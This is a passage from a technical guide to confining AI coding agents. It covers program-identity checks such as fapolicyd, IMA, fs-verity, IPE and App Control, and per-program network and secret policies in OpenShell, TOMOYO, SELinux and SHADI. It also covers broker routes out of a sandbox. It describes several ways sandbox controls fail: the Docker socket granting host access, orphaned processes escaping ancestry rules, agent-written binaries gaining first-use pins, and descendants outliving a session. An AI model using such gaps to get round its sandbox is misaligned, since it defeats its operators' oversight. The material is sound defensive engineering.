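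A line in the administrator's list contains a path, a size and a SHA-256 digest. The sample in ManKier's *fapolicyd.trust* lists two paths with the same digest but different sizes. At least one entry must be wrong, because files with identical contents have the same size.

It would be natural to assume that fapolicyd compares the digest at each launch, but by default it performs no integrity check. ManKier's *fapolicyd.conf* lists three stricter settings:

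- `size` compares the file's length, which misses a replacement of the same length.
- `ima` also compares a hash that the kernel's integrity system stores with the file.
- `sha256` computes the file's digest and also checks the size.

By default, a listed file is trusted because of its location. Oracle's *About the Trust Database* acknowledges that integrity checks would stop someone who changes a file at a trusted location, but advises against them because they increase the risk of system deadlock. A team that follows this advice depends on the permissions of its program directories. If it turns the checks on instead, it should restart services after updating them, because a running service may lose its trusted status when the database receives the new digest.

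Fapolicyd can also check files that an interpreter opens. This rule lets one version of Python open Python source files if they are in the trust database:

```
allow perm=open exe=/usr/bin/python3.7 : ftype=text/x-python trust=1
```

A later rule has to deny everything else. Red Hat describes the default policy as requiring trust for every program, library and interpreted-language module. In the `make test` example, this would block the project's own test script until an administrator listed it. With digest checks on, each edit to the script would then require a new entry, which is hardly workable for code that an agent keeps changing.

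Fapolicyd watches only ext4, xfs and tmpfs file systems unless an administrator configures others, and bind mounts and overlays normally hide accesses on the file systems beneath them. Containers often use both, so fapolicyd on the host may not cover an agent in a container. An administrator can also exclude a mount point to save time, but a trusted interpreter can then read and act on files there without any check.

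### IMA and fs-verity

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) has a measurement function that records hashes of files in a log. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* states that measurement requires a TPM, a security chip that can attest to the log's integrity, and an independent verifier to check it. Measurement provides evidence about what ran but does not block a launch.

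A separate function, appraisal, can block access to a file whose hash or signature does not match the expected value, according to openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm*. IMA keeps the expected values in extended attributes, metadata stored alongside the file, so a copy made without these attributes loses its signature.

The choice of policy matters for agents. IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* gives `appraise_tcb` as the typical initial setting, which appraises all files owned by root. A program that an agent writes under an ordinary user account is outside that policy. A rule that applies to every program launch would include it:

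```
appraise func=BPRM_CHECK digest_type=verity appraise_type=sigv3
```

This example rule from the Linux kernel documentation uses `BPRM_CHECK` to select program launches and requires a signature over an fs-verity digest. Libraries need a separate rule because a process maps them into memory instead of launching them.

Fs-verity makes the kernel check a file's contents every time it reads them from storage. When someone enables it on a file, the file system divides the contents into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It groups these hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root of the tree that these hashes form.

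A 4 KiB block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each. A 16 MiB program has 4,096 blocks of data, whose hashes fill 32 blocks. The hashes of those 32 blocks fit in one last block, whose hash is the root. To verify a block of the program, the kernel needs only the hashes on the path from that block to the root. The final digest covers the root, the file's size and the tree's settings, and the kernel can return it in constant time regardless of file size.

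According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, nobody can open a protected file for writing, even if its permissions allow it, and reading altered data fails. This removes the worry about changes made after the digest is computed. But people can still rename or delete the file, and copies of it are unprotected. An agent with write access to the directory could therefore replace the protected program with an unprotected one. Fs-verity would not prevent this, because it verifies only files on which someone has enabled it. The IMA rule adds the missing policy by blocking any program without the right signature.

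### App Control on Windows

Windows App Control, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, uses a policy that specifies which drivers and applications Windows may run. The policy's file rules set out how to identify the applications an organisation trusts, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*. A rule can identify a file by its hash, signer, path or attributes such as its product name. Administrators can try out a policy in audit mode.

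For path rules, App Control checks at run time whether ordinary users can write to the file. Microsoft documents an option that turns this check off, but an organisation that relies on path rules should leave the check on. According to Microsoft, the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers hash and publisher rules suitable when correctly implemented, but adds a condition about file system permissions for path rules.

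Signatures can also fail for technical reasons. App Control, for example, does not support signatures based on elliptic-curve cryptography, so a program properly signed with one may need a hash rule instead.

### An approved program can run unapproved code

All these systems identify a file, but a process may run code from elsewhere. The python3 in the `make test` example can have the right path, digest and signature and still run a test script that someone recently changed. The kernel treats launching python3 as an exec, but reading the script as an ordinary file read. The same applies to make and its makefile, and to bash and the text that the runtime gives it.

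Compiled programs can also gain code after launch. They load libraries, and their startup options, environment and configuration files may add more code. Some programs generate machine code as they run, as Node.js does to speed up JavaScript, and that code has no file to compare with a digest.

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another Linux security module, can require an approved digest or signature when a process launches a program and when it maps a library into memory as code. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, IPE cannot verify generated code, and it can verify a script passed to an interpreter only with the interpreter's help.

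On Windows, Microsoft recommends blocking PowerShell, the build program MSBuild and the script host `wscript.exe` unless the business absolutely needs them, because attackers can use these legitimate programs to get around App Control. This is good advice for a payment terminal, but a coding agent's work usually involves running scripts and builds.

### Asking the kernel about a script

Linux now lets interpreters check whether a script is allowed to run. In *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, Salaün (2024) set out to apply the same security restrictions to `./script.py` and `python script.py`. Without this check, python3 will still read and run a script from a directory where an administrator has forbidden execution.

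The new flag is AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which an interpreter adds to the system call execveat, a form of exec. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the exchange:

1. The interpreter opens the script.
2. It calls execveat with the flag and the open file descriptor. Using the descriptor instead of the path prevents anyone from substituting another file between the check and the read.
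3. The kernel applies the checks it would make for a real launch. These include file permissions, mount options and the rules of security modules such as IPE.
4. The kernel returns 0 if it would allow the launch, or an error if it would not. It does not start anything.
5. The interpreter decides whether to act on the answer.

Two secure bits, which are settings the kernel keeps for each process, indicate how strict the interpreter should be. If `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` is set, the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. If `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is set, it should refuse typed commands and code supplied as an argument.

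| RESTRICT_FILE | DENY_INTERACTIVE | What a cooperating interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Runs everything, but still asks, so that administrators can log the answers |
| 1 | 0 | Refuses files that fail the check and accepts typed commands |
| 0 | 1 | Runs any script file and refuses typed commands |
| 1 | 1 | Refuses both typed commands and files that fail the check |

An interpreter with the second bit set should run text from an open descriptor, such as standard input, only if that descriptor passes the check. According to the Linux kernel commit that introduced the bits, a launcher can set them without special privileges, and child processes inherit them. The launcher should set the corresponding lock bits so that descendants cannot change these settings.

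The kernel cannot enforce these settings itself, because it cannot detect whether python3 is reading a file as code or as data. A script will still run if its interpreter doesn't check with the kernel first or disregards the result.

`SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` would cause trouble for a coding agent as soon as bash supported it. Bash commonly receives the agent's command as an argument, and sh receives make's recipe lines the same way, so neither shell would run them. `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` is more practical, but it adds little if the check depends only on file permissions, because an agent can mark its own script as executable. Mounting the workspace with `noexec`, which forbids launching programs from it, or requiring signatures through IPE would prevent this. The agent then couldn't run the code it writes, which is consistent with the purpose of Salaün's design, to restrict users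 to scripts that the system provides and trusts.

### Kernel support and interpreter support

The flag and the secure bits entered the kernel on 23 January 2025 for Linux 6.14 (Linux kernel, *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*). At first, IPE could apply its policy to the interpreter but not to the script. Huang (2025, *ipe*) added a hook that applies the policy when an interpreter requests a check on a file. Phoronix reported that the hook was added in Linux 6.19.

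Interpreters have been slower. In December 2024, Salaün listed the C library and script interpreters as still needing changes, and Python had only a proof of concept, written for an earlier version of the patches. The Linux kernel documentation for release 7.2 still warns that existing interpreters get no automatic support. There is no clear evidence that standard releases of Python, bash or Node.js make the call in 2026, so installing a new kernel may not solve the problem. An engineer can test an interpreter by setting `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` and giving it a harmless script that lacks execute permission. If the script runs, the interpreter isn't enforcing the check.

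The approach can work where one organisation controls the whole system. CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system, used the original form of this mechanism for more than a decade, with patched versions of bash, Perl, Python and Java. ChromeOS patched its C library to refuse to load some libraries from `noexec` mounts. Salaün points out that the kernel isn't involved in the ChromeOS check, so the check doesn't use file permissions or security modules.

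### Where identity is worth enforcing

Identity is most useful on a machine that runs a small, fixed set of programs. The IPE documentation recommends the module for devices with a clearly defined purpose, such as a network firewall, where the owner supplies all the software. It describes IPE as far from suitable for general-purpose computers, partly because suppliers usually sign packages but not the individual files in them.

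For example, an agent might convert documents with three compiled programs, which its runtime launches directly without a shell. An operator can put the programs and their libraries on a read-only file system and use dm-verity, which verifies a whole storage device much as fs-verity verifies a file. IPE can then block the execution of files from anywhere else. The operator installs updates as a new image, so there is no need to maintain a digest for each file. Removing the shell and other interpreters from the image eliminates most of the ways to run unapproved code.

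A coding agent needs a more modest policy. Identity checks are worthwhile for tools from outside the workspace, especially the program that sets up the sandbox and any program that receives extra access. Installing these tools in directories the agent cannot write to gives much of the benefit, even without digests. Code in the workspace changes too often to approve by digest, so it should run inside the sandbox with no more access than an unknown program gets.

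## Giving different descendants different access

In `make test`, the Python tests start git to fetch sample data from the code host. The tests don't need to connect to the host themselves, and they are more likely than git to contain hostile code. A boundary around the whole process tree gives both the same network access. A finer policy would let git connect but block the tests from connecting, even though git is their descendant.

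Landlock and seccomp can't do this alone, because git would also lose any access the launcher took away from python3. Something that can observe every process in the tree, such as the kernel or a proxy outside the tree, has to allow or deny each connection when a process requests it.

### Four bases for the decision

The access decision can depend on the requesting process, any of its ancestors, the full history of program launches that led to it, or its security domain. A security domain is a label that the kernel attaches to a process and changes only according to stated rules. The table shows how each option applies to git-remote-https, the program that opens the connection.

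| Basis | What the policy looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting process | git-remote-https | A firewall rule for one program |
| Ancestors | git, python3, sh, make, bash and the programs above them | OpenShell |
| Launch history | The ordered list of programs launched on the way to git-remote-https | TOMOYO Linux |
| Security domain | A label such as `agent_git_t` | SELinux, AppArmor |

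Checking only the requesting process gives access to the fewest programs. But the operator has to know that git uses a separate program for network requests, because a rule that names only git would not match those requests. If the policy also checks the process's ancestors, the operator can name just git.

### How OpenShell binds a connection to a program

Each named entry in OpenShell's network policy lists endpoints (hosts and ports) and binaries (the programs that may use them). OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the program match in the same entry, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. If one entry lets git reach the code host and another lets curl reach a different site, those entries don't let curl reach the code host.

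An entry for the running example could look like this, using the fields in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*:

```yaml
network_policies:
  sample_data:
    name: sample-data
    endpoints:
      - host: code.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/team/sample-data.git/info/refs*"
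              query:
                service: "git-upload-pack"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/team/sample-data.git/git-upload-pack"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
```

The two rules cover the requests that git makes when it fetches from one repository. A push uses a different address, so OpenShell would refuse it. The line `enforcement: enforce` is necessary because by default OpenShell logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. To read the requests, OpenShell's proxy decrypts the connection using a certificate authority that OpenShell creates for the sandbox and adds to git's trusted list.

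Let p be the process that asks to connect to destination d, and let A(p) be the set of its ancestors. For a policy entry e, let E(e) be its endpoints and B(e) its list of programs. OpenShell's test for opening a connection is then:

allow(p, d) ⇔ there is an entry e and a process q in {p} ∪ A(p) such that d ∈ E(e), path(q) ∈ B(e) and digest(q) = pin(path(q))

Here pin(path(q)) is the first-use digest pin for that path. According to NVIDIA, missing or conflicting evidence leads to a refusal, just as a mismatch does. An operator who replaces a listed program therefore has to restart the sandbox runtime so it records a new pin.

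On a typical Linux system, git-remote-https is a separate file outside `/usr/bin`, and the entry doesn't list it. When git-remote-https tries to connect, OpenShell finds git among its ancestors. If git's path is on the list and its digest matches, OpenShell allows the connection. When the test script tries to connect by itself, OpenShell checks python3, sh, make, bash and whatever started bash. None of them is on the list, so OpenShell refuses the connection.

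NVIDIA also supplies ready-made entries in NemoClaw, a package for running agents inside OpenShell. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a GitHub preset that lets only `/usr/bin/git` reach `github.com`. It adds that operators can allow any executable by omitting the list of programs, but according to OpenShell's documentation, every entry must include a list. Operators should write the list explicitly, so that the result doesn't depend on which page is right for their version.

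### What happens when someone adds python3

If a new test contacts the code host directly from Python, OpenShell refuses the connection and logs the host, port, calling program and reason. The logged program is python3, so the obvious fix is to add it to the list that includes git.

That one line allows much more than the new test. Suppose each of the six programs in `make test` runs in its own process, and the test script also starts 20 helper programs that don't need the network. The tree then has 26 processes.

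| Programs on the list | Processes that can connect |
|---|---|
| git-remote-https | 1 |
| git | 2 |
| git and python3 | 23 |
| git, python3 and make | 25 |
| bash | 26 |

Adding python3 gives 21 more processes access: python3 itself and the 20 helpers. If the tests later start more helpers, those will also have access, without any change to the policy file. The request rules still apply, so the extra processes can fetch from only one repository.

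Inheritance works in opposite directions here. Let a₁ to aₙ be the ancestors of p. If R(x) is the access left by the restrictions applied at process x, and G(x) is the set of endpoints listed for the program in x, then:

- with inherited restrictions, access(p) = R(p) ∩ R(a₁) ∩ … ∩ R(aₙ)
- with inherited permission, access(p) = G(p) ∪ G(a₁) ∪ … ∪ G(aₙ)

A list of permissions takes the union of the ancestors' rules, so another ancestor can only widen a process's access, whereas Landlock takes the intersection, so another ancestor can only narrow it. A rule near the top of the tree is therefore the most permissive one in such a list, although an engineer used to Landlock may expect it to be the cautious choice.

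The agent program is the extreme case. The full example in NVIDIA's policy reference gives Claude Code, Node.js and GitHub's `gh` read-only access to GitHub's API. If Claude Code runs inside the sandbox and starts its commands there, it is an ancestor of all of them, so every test and library can use the same access. This may be acceptable for read-only requests, but it would be a poor way to grant permission to merge pull requests.

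Interpreters cause a related problem. An example in *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets `/usr/bin/pip` and `/usr/local/bin/uv`, two tools that install Python packages, reach the Python package index. Pip is normally a Python script, so the kernel records the running program as python3. If OpenShell ignores paths on the command line, as its current documentation says, the entry for pip won't match. The operator would have to list python3, which would let every Python program in the sandbox reach the index. Uv is compiled, so it matches directly, but any build script it runs while installing a package inherits its access.

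Directory patterns can widen access further. NVIDIA's example, `/sandbox/.vscode-server/**`, matches every program below that directory, and the sample policies make `/sandbox` writable. If the agent puts a new program in the matched directory, OpenShell has no earlier digest for that path, so it pins the first one it computes. Listed programs are safer in `/usr`, which OpenShell keeps read-only by default.

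A policy can also use ancestry to take access away. In March 2026, Santa, a tool that controls which programs run on Macs, gained an `ancestors` field for this purpose. *Announcing Santa 2026.2* (White, 2026) says the field lists a program's parents up to the first process on the machine, with each one's path and signing information. White's example allows Apple's copy of curl to run unless Claude started it. Under this rule, a longer list of ancestors can only add reasons to refuse. But other programs can still make the same request, so the rule also needs a network limit.

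### Launch histories in TOMOYO Linux

TOMOYO Linux is a security module that has been part of the mainline kernel since 2009. It assigns each process to a domain named after the sequence of programs launched since the machine started. The domain for the last program in `make test` might end like this:

```
/usr/bin/bash /usr/bin/make /usr/bin/sh /usr/bin/python3
/usr/bin/git /usr/lib/git-core/git-remote-https
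```

Each domain has its own list of permitted files, network addresses and program launches. An administrator can let the domain above connect to the code host but give no network access to the one that ends in python3. A git process that the developer starts from a terminal has a different history and so a different domain.

This is more precise than searching for ancestors, because processes don't pass their permissions to their descendants. Adding a network address to python3's domain doesn't give access to the programs python3 starts, since each of them moves to its own domain. Python code running inside python3 does gain access.

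The history also includes programs that are no longer running. If bash replaces itself with make, TOMOYO's domain name still contains bash, but a search of the live process tree finds no bash above make. A child created by fork keeps its parent's domain, and each exec extends the domain name.

The drawback is the number of domains. If someone adds a wrapper script to the makefile, every program below it has a new history, and the old permissions no longer apply. Git may also start a second copy of itself before git-remote-https, which adds another step to the history. TOMOYO has a learning mode that records what programs do and writes the rules, but an administrator shouldn't run it while untrusted code is in the tree, because it would write rules allowing whatever that code does. The policy language can also start a fresh history at a chosen program. Even so, TOMOYO suits a fixed server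 better than a repository whose build changes every day.

### Transition rules in SELinux and AppArmor

SELinux labels every process and every file. The part of a process's label that decides its access is its domain. A program normally runs in the domain of the process that launched it, unless a transition rule changes the domain at exec:

```
type_transition agent_test_t git_exec_t : process agent_git_t;
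```

With this rule, when a process in the test domain executes a file labelled `git_exec_t`, the kernel puts the process in `agent_git_t`. The policy must also allow the test domain to execute the file and enter `agent_git_t`, and allow files labelled `git_exec_t` as entry points to that domain. If the agent copies git into the workspace, the copy normally takes the workspace's label, so running it triggers no transition.

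No rule moves `git-remote-https`, so it then stays in `agent_git_t`, as does any hook that git runs. This widens access in the same way as OpenShell's ancestor rule, but SELinux policy can stop the widening at a chosen point. For example, a second rule can move programs launched from the workspace back to the test domain. The policy writer also has to consider shells, since git can run a helper through `sh`, whose file has its own label.

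AppArmor, another Linux security module, attaches a profile to a process and uses file paths in its rules. Part of a profile for the tests could read:

```
/usr/bin/python3* ix,
/usr/bin/git Cx -> git_fetch,
```

The `ix` rule keeps python3 in the current profile. The `Cx` rule moves git to a child profile called `git_fetch`, which has its own permissions. The capital `C` also makes the system discard environment variables that could load extra code into git. Because AppArmor identifies programs by path, the directories that hold these programs have to be read-only for the agent.

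Both modules partly conflict with the no_new_privs bit that agent sandboxes set. When the bit is set, SELinux makes an automatic transition only if the new domain has no more access than the old one or the policy explicitly permits the transition under the bit. Otherwise the program starts in the old domain. In the running example, git would stay in the test domain and fail to connect, which is safe but hard to diagnose. AppArmor restricts transitions in a similar way.

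Neither module makes it easy to name a server in a rule. SELinux's ordinary rule for outgoing connections covers port numbers, and AppArmor's long-standing network rules cover kinds of socket. A practical design combines a domain with a proxy. On a local Unix socket, the proxy can get the connecting process's security label from the kernel and use it to determine which servers to allow. It doesn't need to search the process tree because the kernel keeps the label with the process across fork and exec.

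This approach needs an administrator to install the policy, and a developer's Mac has neither module. For a company that runs agents on its own Linux servers, this is the most dependable way to give git and the tests different access within one process tree.

### Losing track of a process

A proxy that grants access based on a process's ancestry has to find the process behind a connection, identify its program and then do the same for each ancestor. The processes keep running during these checks, so some may exit or launch other programs before the proxy finishes.

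A proxy that identifies processes by number can make mistakes, because the kernel can reuse a number once its process has gone. If a process asks for a connection and exits, a slow proxy may look up its number and find an unrelated process. On Linux, the proxy can prevent this mistake by using a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one particular process even if its number is reused. The proxy obtains the pidfd with the request, reads the program's details by number, and then uses the pidfd to check that the process still exists. If it does, the number can't have passed to another process in between. If it doesn't, the proxy should refuse the request.

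A handle identifies a process, not the program it is running. The process can replace that program with another while the handle stays valid, so a proxy that checks late may find the new program instead of the one that made the request. The safest time to check is while the kernel holds the request and the process waits for an answer.

A process can also outlive its parent. Linux then gives it a new parent, normally the first process in the container or an ancestor that has volunteered to adopt orphans. The new parent was usually an ancestor already, so the change removes programs from the list of ancestors without adding any. The effect depends on the kind of policy:

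| Policy | What happens when a listed ancestor exits |
|---|---|
| Listed ancestors grant access | The orphan may lose access that it should have |
| Listed ancestors remove access | The orphan may escape a limit that it should have |

In OpenShell, a background process that git leaves behind might fail to connect, which someone would notice. Under a rule like the curl example, a lost ancestor could let the program run, probably unnoticed. A monitor that enforces restrictions by ancestry should therefore record each process's origin when the process starts, because reconstructing the tree later may miss parents that have already exited.

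Control groups are a simpler record. Each is a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, mainly to limit memory and processor time. A child starts in its parent's group and stays there after an exec or after the parent exits, unless a process with permission moves it. The kernel can apply network rules to a whole group and can kill all its members at once. To give git different access from its parent, however, something has to put it in its own group, and in `make test` the untrusted test script starts git. Control groups therefore work better for marking a whole command than for separating one descendant from its parent.

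Git could also open an approved connection and then start a helper that inherits the descriptor and sends data over it, without opening a new connection for the proxy to check. Programs that receive special access should therefore mark their connections close-on-exec. A proxy can also check each HTTP request against method and path rules, as OpenShell can, which limits an inherited connection to permitted requests.

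### The dispute over OpenShell's program matching

Colin Walters (2026) proposed removing program matching from OpenShell. His pull request, ready for review on 21 May 2026, would have applied network policy equally to all code in the sandbox. OpenShell would then have resembled the many other network controls that don't distinguish programs by name. Walters argued that identifying a program through `/proc/<pid>/exe` is hard to make reliable, and contrasted it with SELinux, whose domains persist across exec. He noted that a strong version of program matching would need something like trusted_for, an earlier form of the kernel check that interpreters can use to determine whether a script may run.

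The proposal fits a view that Walters (2026) had set out two months earlier in *Agent security is just security*: agents require no new fundamental security technology, since most already execute arbitrary code as a feature. On that view, a sandbox should assume that any process inside it may be hostile, and trusting one process more than the others needs strong justification.

Derek Carr, a collaborator on the project, replied that contributors would meet before dropping the goal. They wanted to reassess after pending work on the boundary between the proxy and the sandbox. The pull request is now closed. OpenShell's November 2026 documentation still describes the feature, but the wording about how it works has changed.

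| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of identity | The proxy reads `/proc/<pid>/exe` | The "trusted isolation boundary" observes it |
| Ancestors | The proxy walks the process tree | Policy can authorise the program that owns the connection or an ancestor |
| Command line | The proxy parses it to find script interpreters | Helps with diagnosis and never grants access |
| Digest | Pinned on first use; a mismatch leads to refusal | The same, and missing or conflicting evidence also leads to refusal |

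Some of these changes address Walters's concern. The command line was never reliable evidence, and in June NVIDIA did not say whether a path found there could grant access. The rule about missing evidence also determines what happens when a process disappears during the check.

The November text doesn't name the kernel interface that supplies the identity, and in October NVIDIA's NemoClaw page still described the search through `/proc`. This isn't enough to conclude that OpenShell has solved the problems of short-lived processes and lost parents. According to the text, however, OpenShell refuses access when the identity is uncertain.

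The surrounding architecture also changed. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside every sandbox that launched the agent and ran the proxy. By November, a runtime inside the sandbox sent each connection request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel, and the container system or virtual machine blocked direct connections. This looks like the boundary work that Carr wanted to finish first, and it makes the limit on destinations harder to bypass. It helps less with program identity, because the supervisor still depends on the sandbox side to observe which program is making the request.

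Walters was right that even a correct program match doesn't make a connection safe, because the tests can start git at any time and choose its arguments. But removing the feature would have meant losing some protection. When a compromised Python library tries to upload files to the code host in the usual way, program matching refuses the connection because python3 isn't on the list. Without that check, the connection would succeed unless the request rules blocked the upload. The log of refused connections is also useful.

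A sensible compromise is to write the list of endpoints as if every process in the sandbox could use all of them, then add the program names. If the list would be unacceptable without the names, the policy relies on program matching for protection it can't provide.

### Passing a secret to one child program

As with network connections, one descendant may need a password or token that the agent starting it should not have. SHADI is a launcher from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* describes a setting for this case, `process_secret_policy`, in which an operator names a secret, the program that may request its delivery, and the child programs that may receive it.

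The delivery works like this on Unix systems and macOS:

1. The operator's policy permits the agent program to delegate a secret to a particular child, for example a GitHub token to `/usr/bin/curl`.
2. The agent starts the child and requests delivery. It never receives the secret's value.
3. SHADI checks that the child is exactly the named executable. If the policy includes a SHA-256 digest, SHADI checks that too.
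4. SHADI also checks a nonce, a value that belongs to this one launch, so that an old request can't serve a new process.
5. The child receives the secret directly from SHADI.

Permission here passes only to one named child. A sibling doesn't get it, and a grandchild gets it only if the child passes the secret on. In OpenShell, by comparison, a listed program's access automatically extends to everything it starts.

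SHADI has another mode that delivers a secret to the launched program itself. For this, AGNTCY now uses a request that works only once, with a check of the process's identity. An inherited file descriptor would be easy to use but riskier, because if the program launched another program before reading the secret, the new program would inherit the descriptor.

Giving a token to curl while hiding its value from the agent achieves little if the agent decides where curl sends it. Curl is a general-purpose program, and its parent writes its arguments. A better recipient is a small program that performs one operation at one fixed address and prints only the result. Limiting that program's network access to the address is still worthwhile in case the program has a fault.

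OpenShell's method is often safer for secrets sent in web requests. It uses placeholders, as OpenAI's hosted containers do, and its proxy inserts the real credential only in requests to approved hosts, ports and paths. SHADI's delivery is more useful when a program needs the secret itself, for example to sign a file, or uses a protocol that the proxy can't read.

SHADI also shows why it is hard to kill every process in a tree. On macOS and Linux, it puts the launched program in a new process group and kills the whole group at the end. AGNTCY expects this to include grandchildren, but a descendant can move to a process group of its own. It might then keep running after the agent's session ends, even if it holds a delivered secret. On Linux, a control group would still include that descendant.

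AGNTCY advises operators to rely on the sandbox rather than on rules that match paths. The advice also applies to rules about secrets, because SHADI can verify which child receives a token, but the sandbox determines where the child can send it.

### Which differences justify separate sandboxes

Running each part of the work in its own sandbox removes the need to identify programs within a shared process tree. But the project may need changes, because the test script can no longer start git as an ordinary child process if git runs in another sandbox.

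The decision depends on what would happen if the tests obtained git's access. They might obtain it if the proxy misidentified a process, if someone added python3 to the list, or if the tests started git with their own arguments.

| Access that one program needs | Suitable arrangement | What the tests could do with the same access |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch from one public repository | One sandbox, with program and request rules | Fetch the same public data |
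| Download packages | Usually one sandbox | Download code that runs under the same limits |
| Push to a shared repository | Separate sandboxes | Publish source code or change other people's work |
| Deploy software or read production data | Separate sandboxes | Damage a live service or copy customer records |

For the fetch in `make test`, OpenShell's program rule is a reasonable extra layer. The request rules already limit the connection to one public repository, so a mistake about which program is connecting has little effect. If the tests later also need a private repository, the operator should reconsider this setup, because any process that obtains git's access could read that repository.

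The connection to a code host doesn't show whether the agent or a test script started a push. It's better to run the tests without the push credential, stop their process tree, and then start a separate sandbox to push the reviewed commits. That sandbox shouldn't run the project's hooks or build scripts, because doing so would give untrusted code access to the credential.

Two containers on one machine still share a kernel. Red Hat (2026) pointed out in July that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor shared a kernel with the agent's programs, so an attack on the kernel could corrupt the controls. In Red Hat's tests, OpenShell alone stopped an attempt to send data out and a virtual machine alone stopped a kernel attack, but only the two together stopped both.

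A virtual machine doesn't make program matching inside it more trustworthy, because only the guest's kernel can directly identify the running program. An attacker who controls that kernel can report any name, including git's. A supervisor outside the machine can still block every destination the policy doesn't list, but the attacker could use any listed destination, whichever program it was meant for. Production credentials and untrusted tests therefore belong in separate virtual machines, each with its own list of destinations.

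## Closing the routes that leave the process tree

Suppose an operator has confined `make test` so that no process in its tree can write outside the workspace or connect to the network. The test script can still affect the rest of the machine if a program outside the tree acts on its requests. One such program is a container daemon, which runs in the background and starts containers on request. The daemon does not descend from the submitted command, so none of the tree's limits apply to it. A process that runs outside the tree and acts on requests from inside it is called a broker.

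The kernel works correctly throughout. It checks whether the script may contact the daemon, and later it checks the daemon's file accesses against the daemon's own rights. No check determines whether the script itself could have done what the daemon does.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem and described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler recorded usage statistics in SYSX, so it had permission to write to any file there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

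The user had no right to write to that file. Hardy concluded that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission that came with its installation, and could not separate them when it opened a file. Programming the compiler to refuse the billing file would not have solved this, because SYSX could hold other sensitive files and the compiler's programmers could not know them all.

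Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The user's own process would open the output file and pass the open file to the compiler. Since the user could not open the billing file, they could not pass it to the compiler. A Unix program can get much of this protection by accepting an open file descriptor instead of a path. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents for the same reason. Capabilities suit new tools well, but most existing daemons and editors accept names and paths, so an engineer will usually need other remedies too.

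Let D be what the operating system lets the tree T do directly, and let A(b) be what broker b will do when the tree asks. The tree's real reach is then:

reach(T) = D ∪ A(b₁) ∪ A(b₂) ∪ … ∪ A(bₙ)

Stricter file and network limits reduce D, but they change the other terms only if they stop processes in the tree from contacting a broker. If a broker checks nothing, A(b) is everything the broker is permitted to do, including whatever it can get other brokers to do. An engineer can block contact with the broker, move the broker inside the boundary, or make it check each request against what the agent is allowed to do.

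### Container daemons and other local sockets

Docker's daemon normally runs as root and listens on a Unix socket at `/var/run/docker.sock`. A process that can connect to this socket can have the daemon start a container with access to the host's files. The daemon and the container's processes are outside the agent's process tree, so the tree's limits don't apply to them. Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` setting can give sandboxed commands access to this socket, which Anthropic warns "would effectively grant access to the host system".

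The launcher should leave the socket out of the tree's mount namespace, because a process can still connect to a socket mounted read-only and send requests. Linux also has abstract sockets, which have no file, and a separate network namespace hides those.

The docker command doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and in May 2026 Anthropic's documentation suggested adding `docker *` to the excluded commands. The docker client then runs outside the sandbox, and the daemon does whatever the command's arguments specify, so users who follow this advice should keep the approval prompt for every docker command. If the tests regularly need containers, it is safer to run a separate daemon inside a virtual machine, where it has root access only to that machine.

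Docker Desktop can also apply a check on the daemon's side. Its Enhanced Container Isolation feature blocks containers from mounting the daemon's socket unless an administrator has approved the image, and the administrator can limit which Docker commands approved containers may use. The feature restricts only containers, so a sandboxed process running directly on the host must be blocked from the socket separately.

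The inventory should include less obvious services that accept requests from other processes, such as build daemons, language servers, device emulators and local databases. In WSL2, Linux programs can start Windows programs by sending a request to the Windows host over a Unix socket. Claude Code's sandbox blocks that socket. The inventory should also include services on network ports, since a sandbox may allow connections to them. GitLab's sandbox for agents, for example, always allows connections to `localhost` and to `host.docker.internal`, a name containers commonly use for the machine they run on. On Linux, `ss -lx` lists the Unix sockets that programs are listening on, and `ss -lt` lists the TCP ports. For each entry, the engineer should find out which program is listening, which user it runs as and whether sandboxed programs can reach it.

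### File tools and separately started tool servers

The agent runtime is itself a broker when it reads or edits a file for the model. Claude Code's file tools follow its permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits, so a path in `sandbox.filesystem.denyRead` prevents a sandboxed script from reading a private key but does not apply to the Read tool. A deny rule in the permission settings covers both, because Claude Code also adds the paths in those rules to the sandbox's configuration:

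```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Edit(~/.ssh/**)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code can also open applications and control the screen, which Anthropic calls computer use. It does this on the user's real desktop, and the user approves each application separately. An approved terminal or editor could let the agent start programs with the user's ordinary access, so unattended agents should have computer use only inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value.

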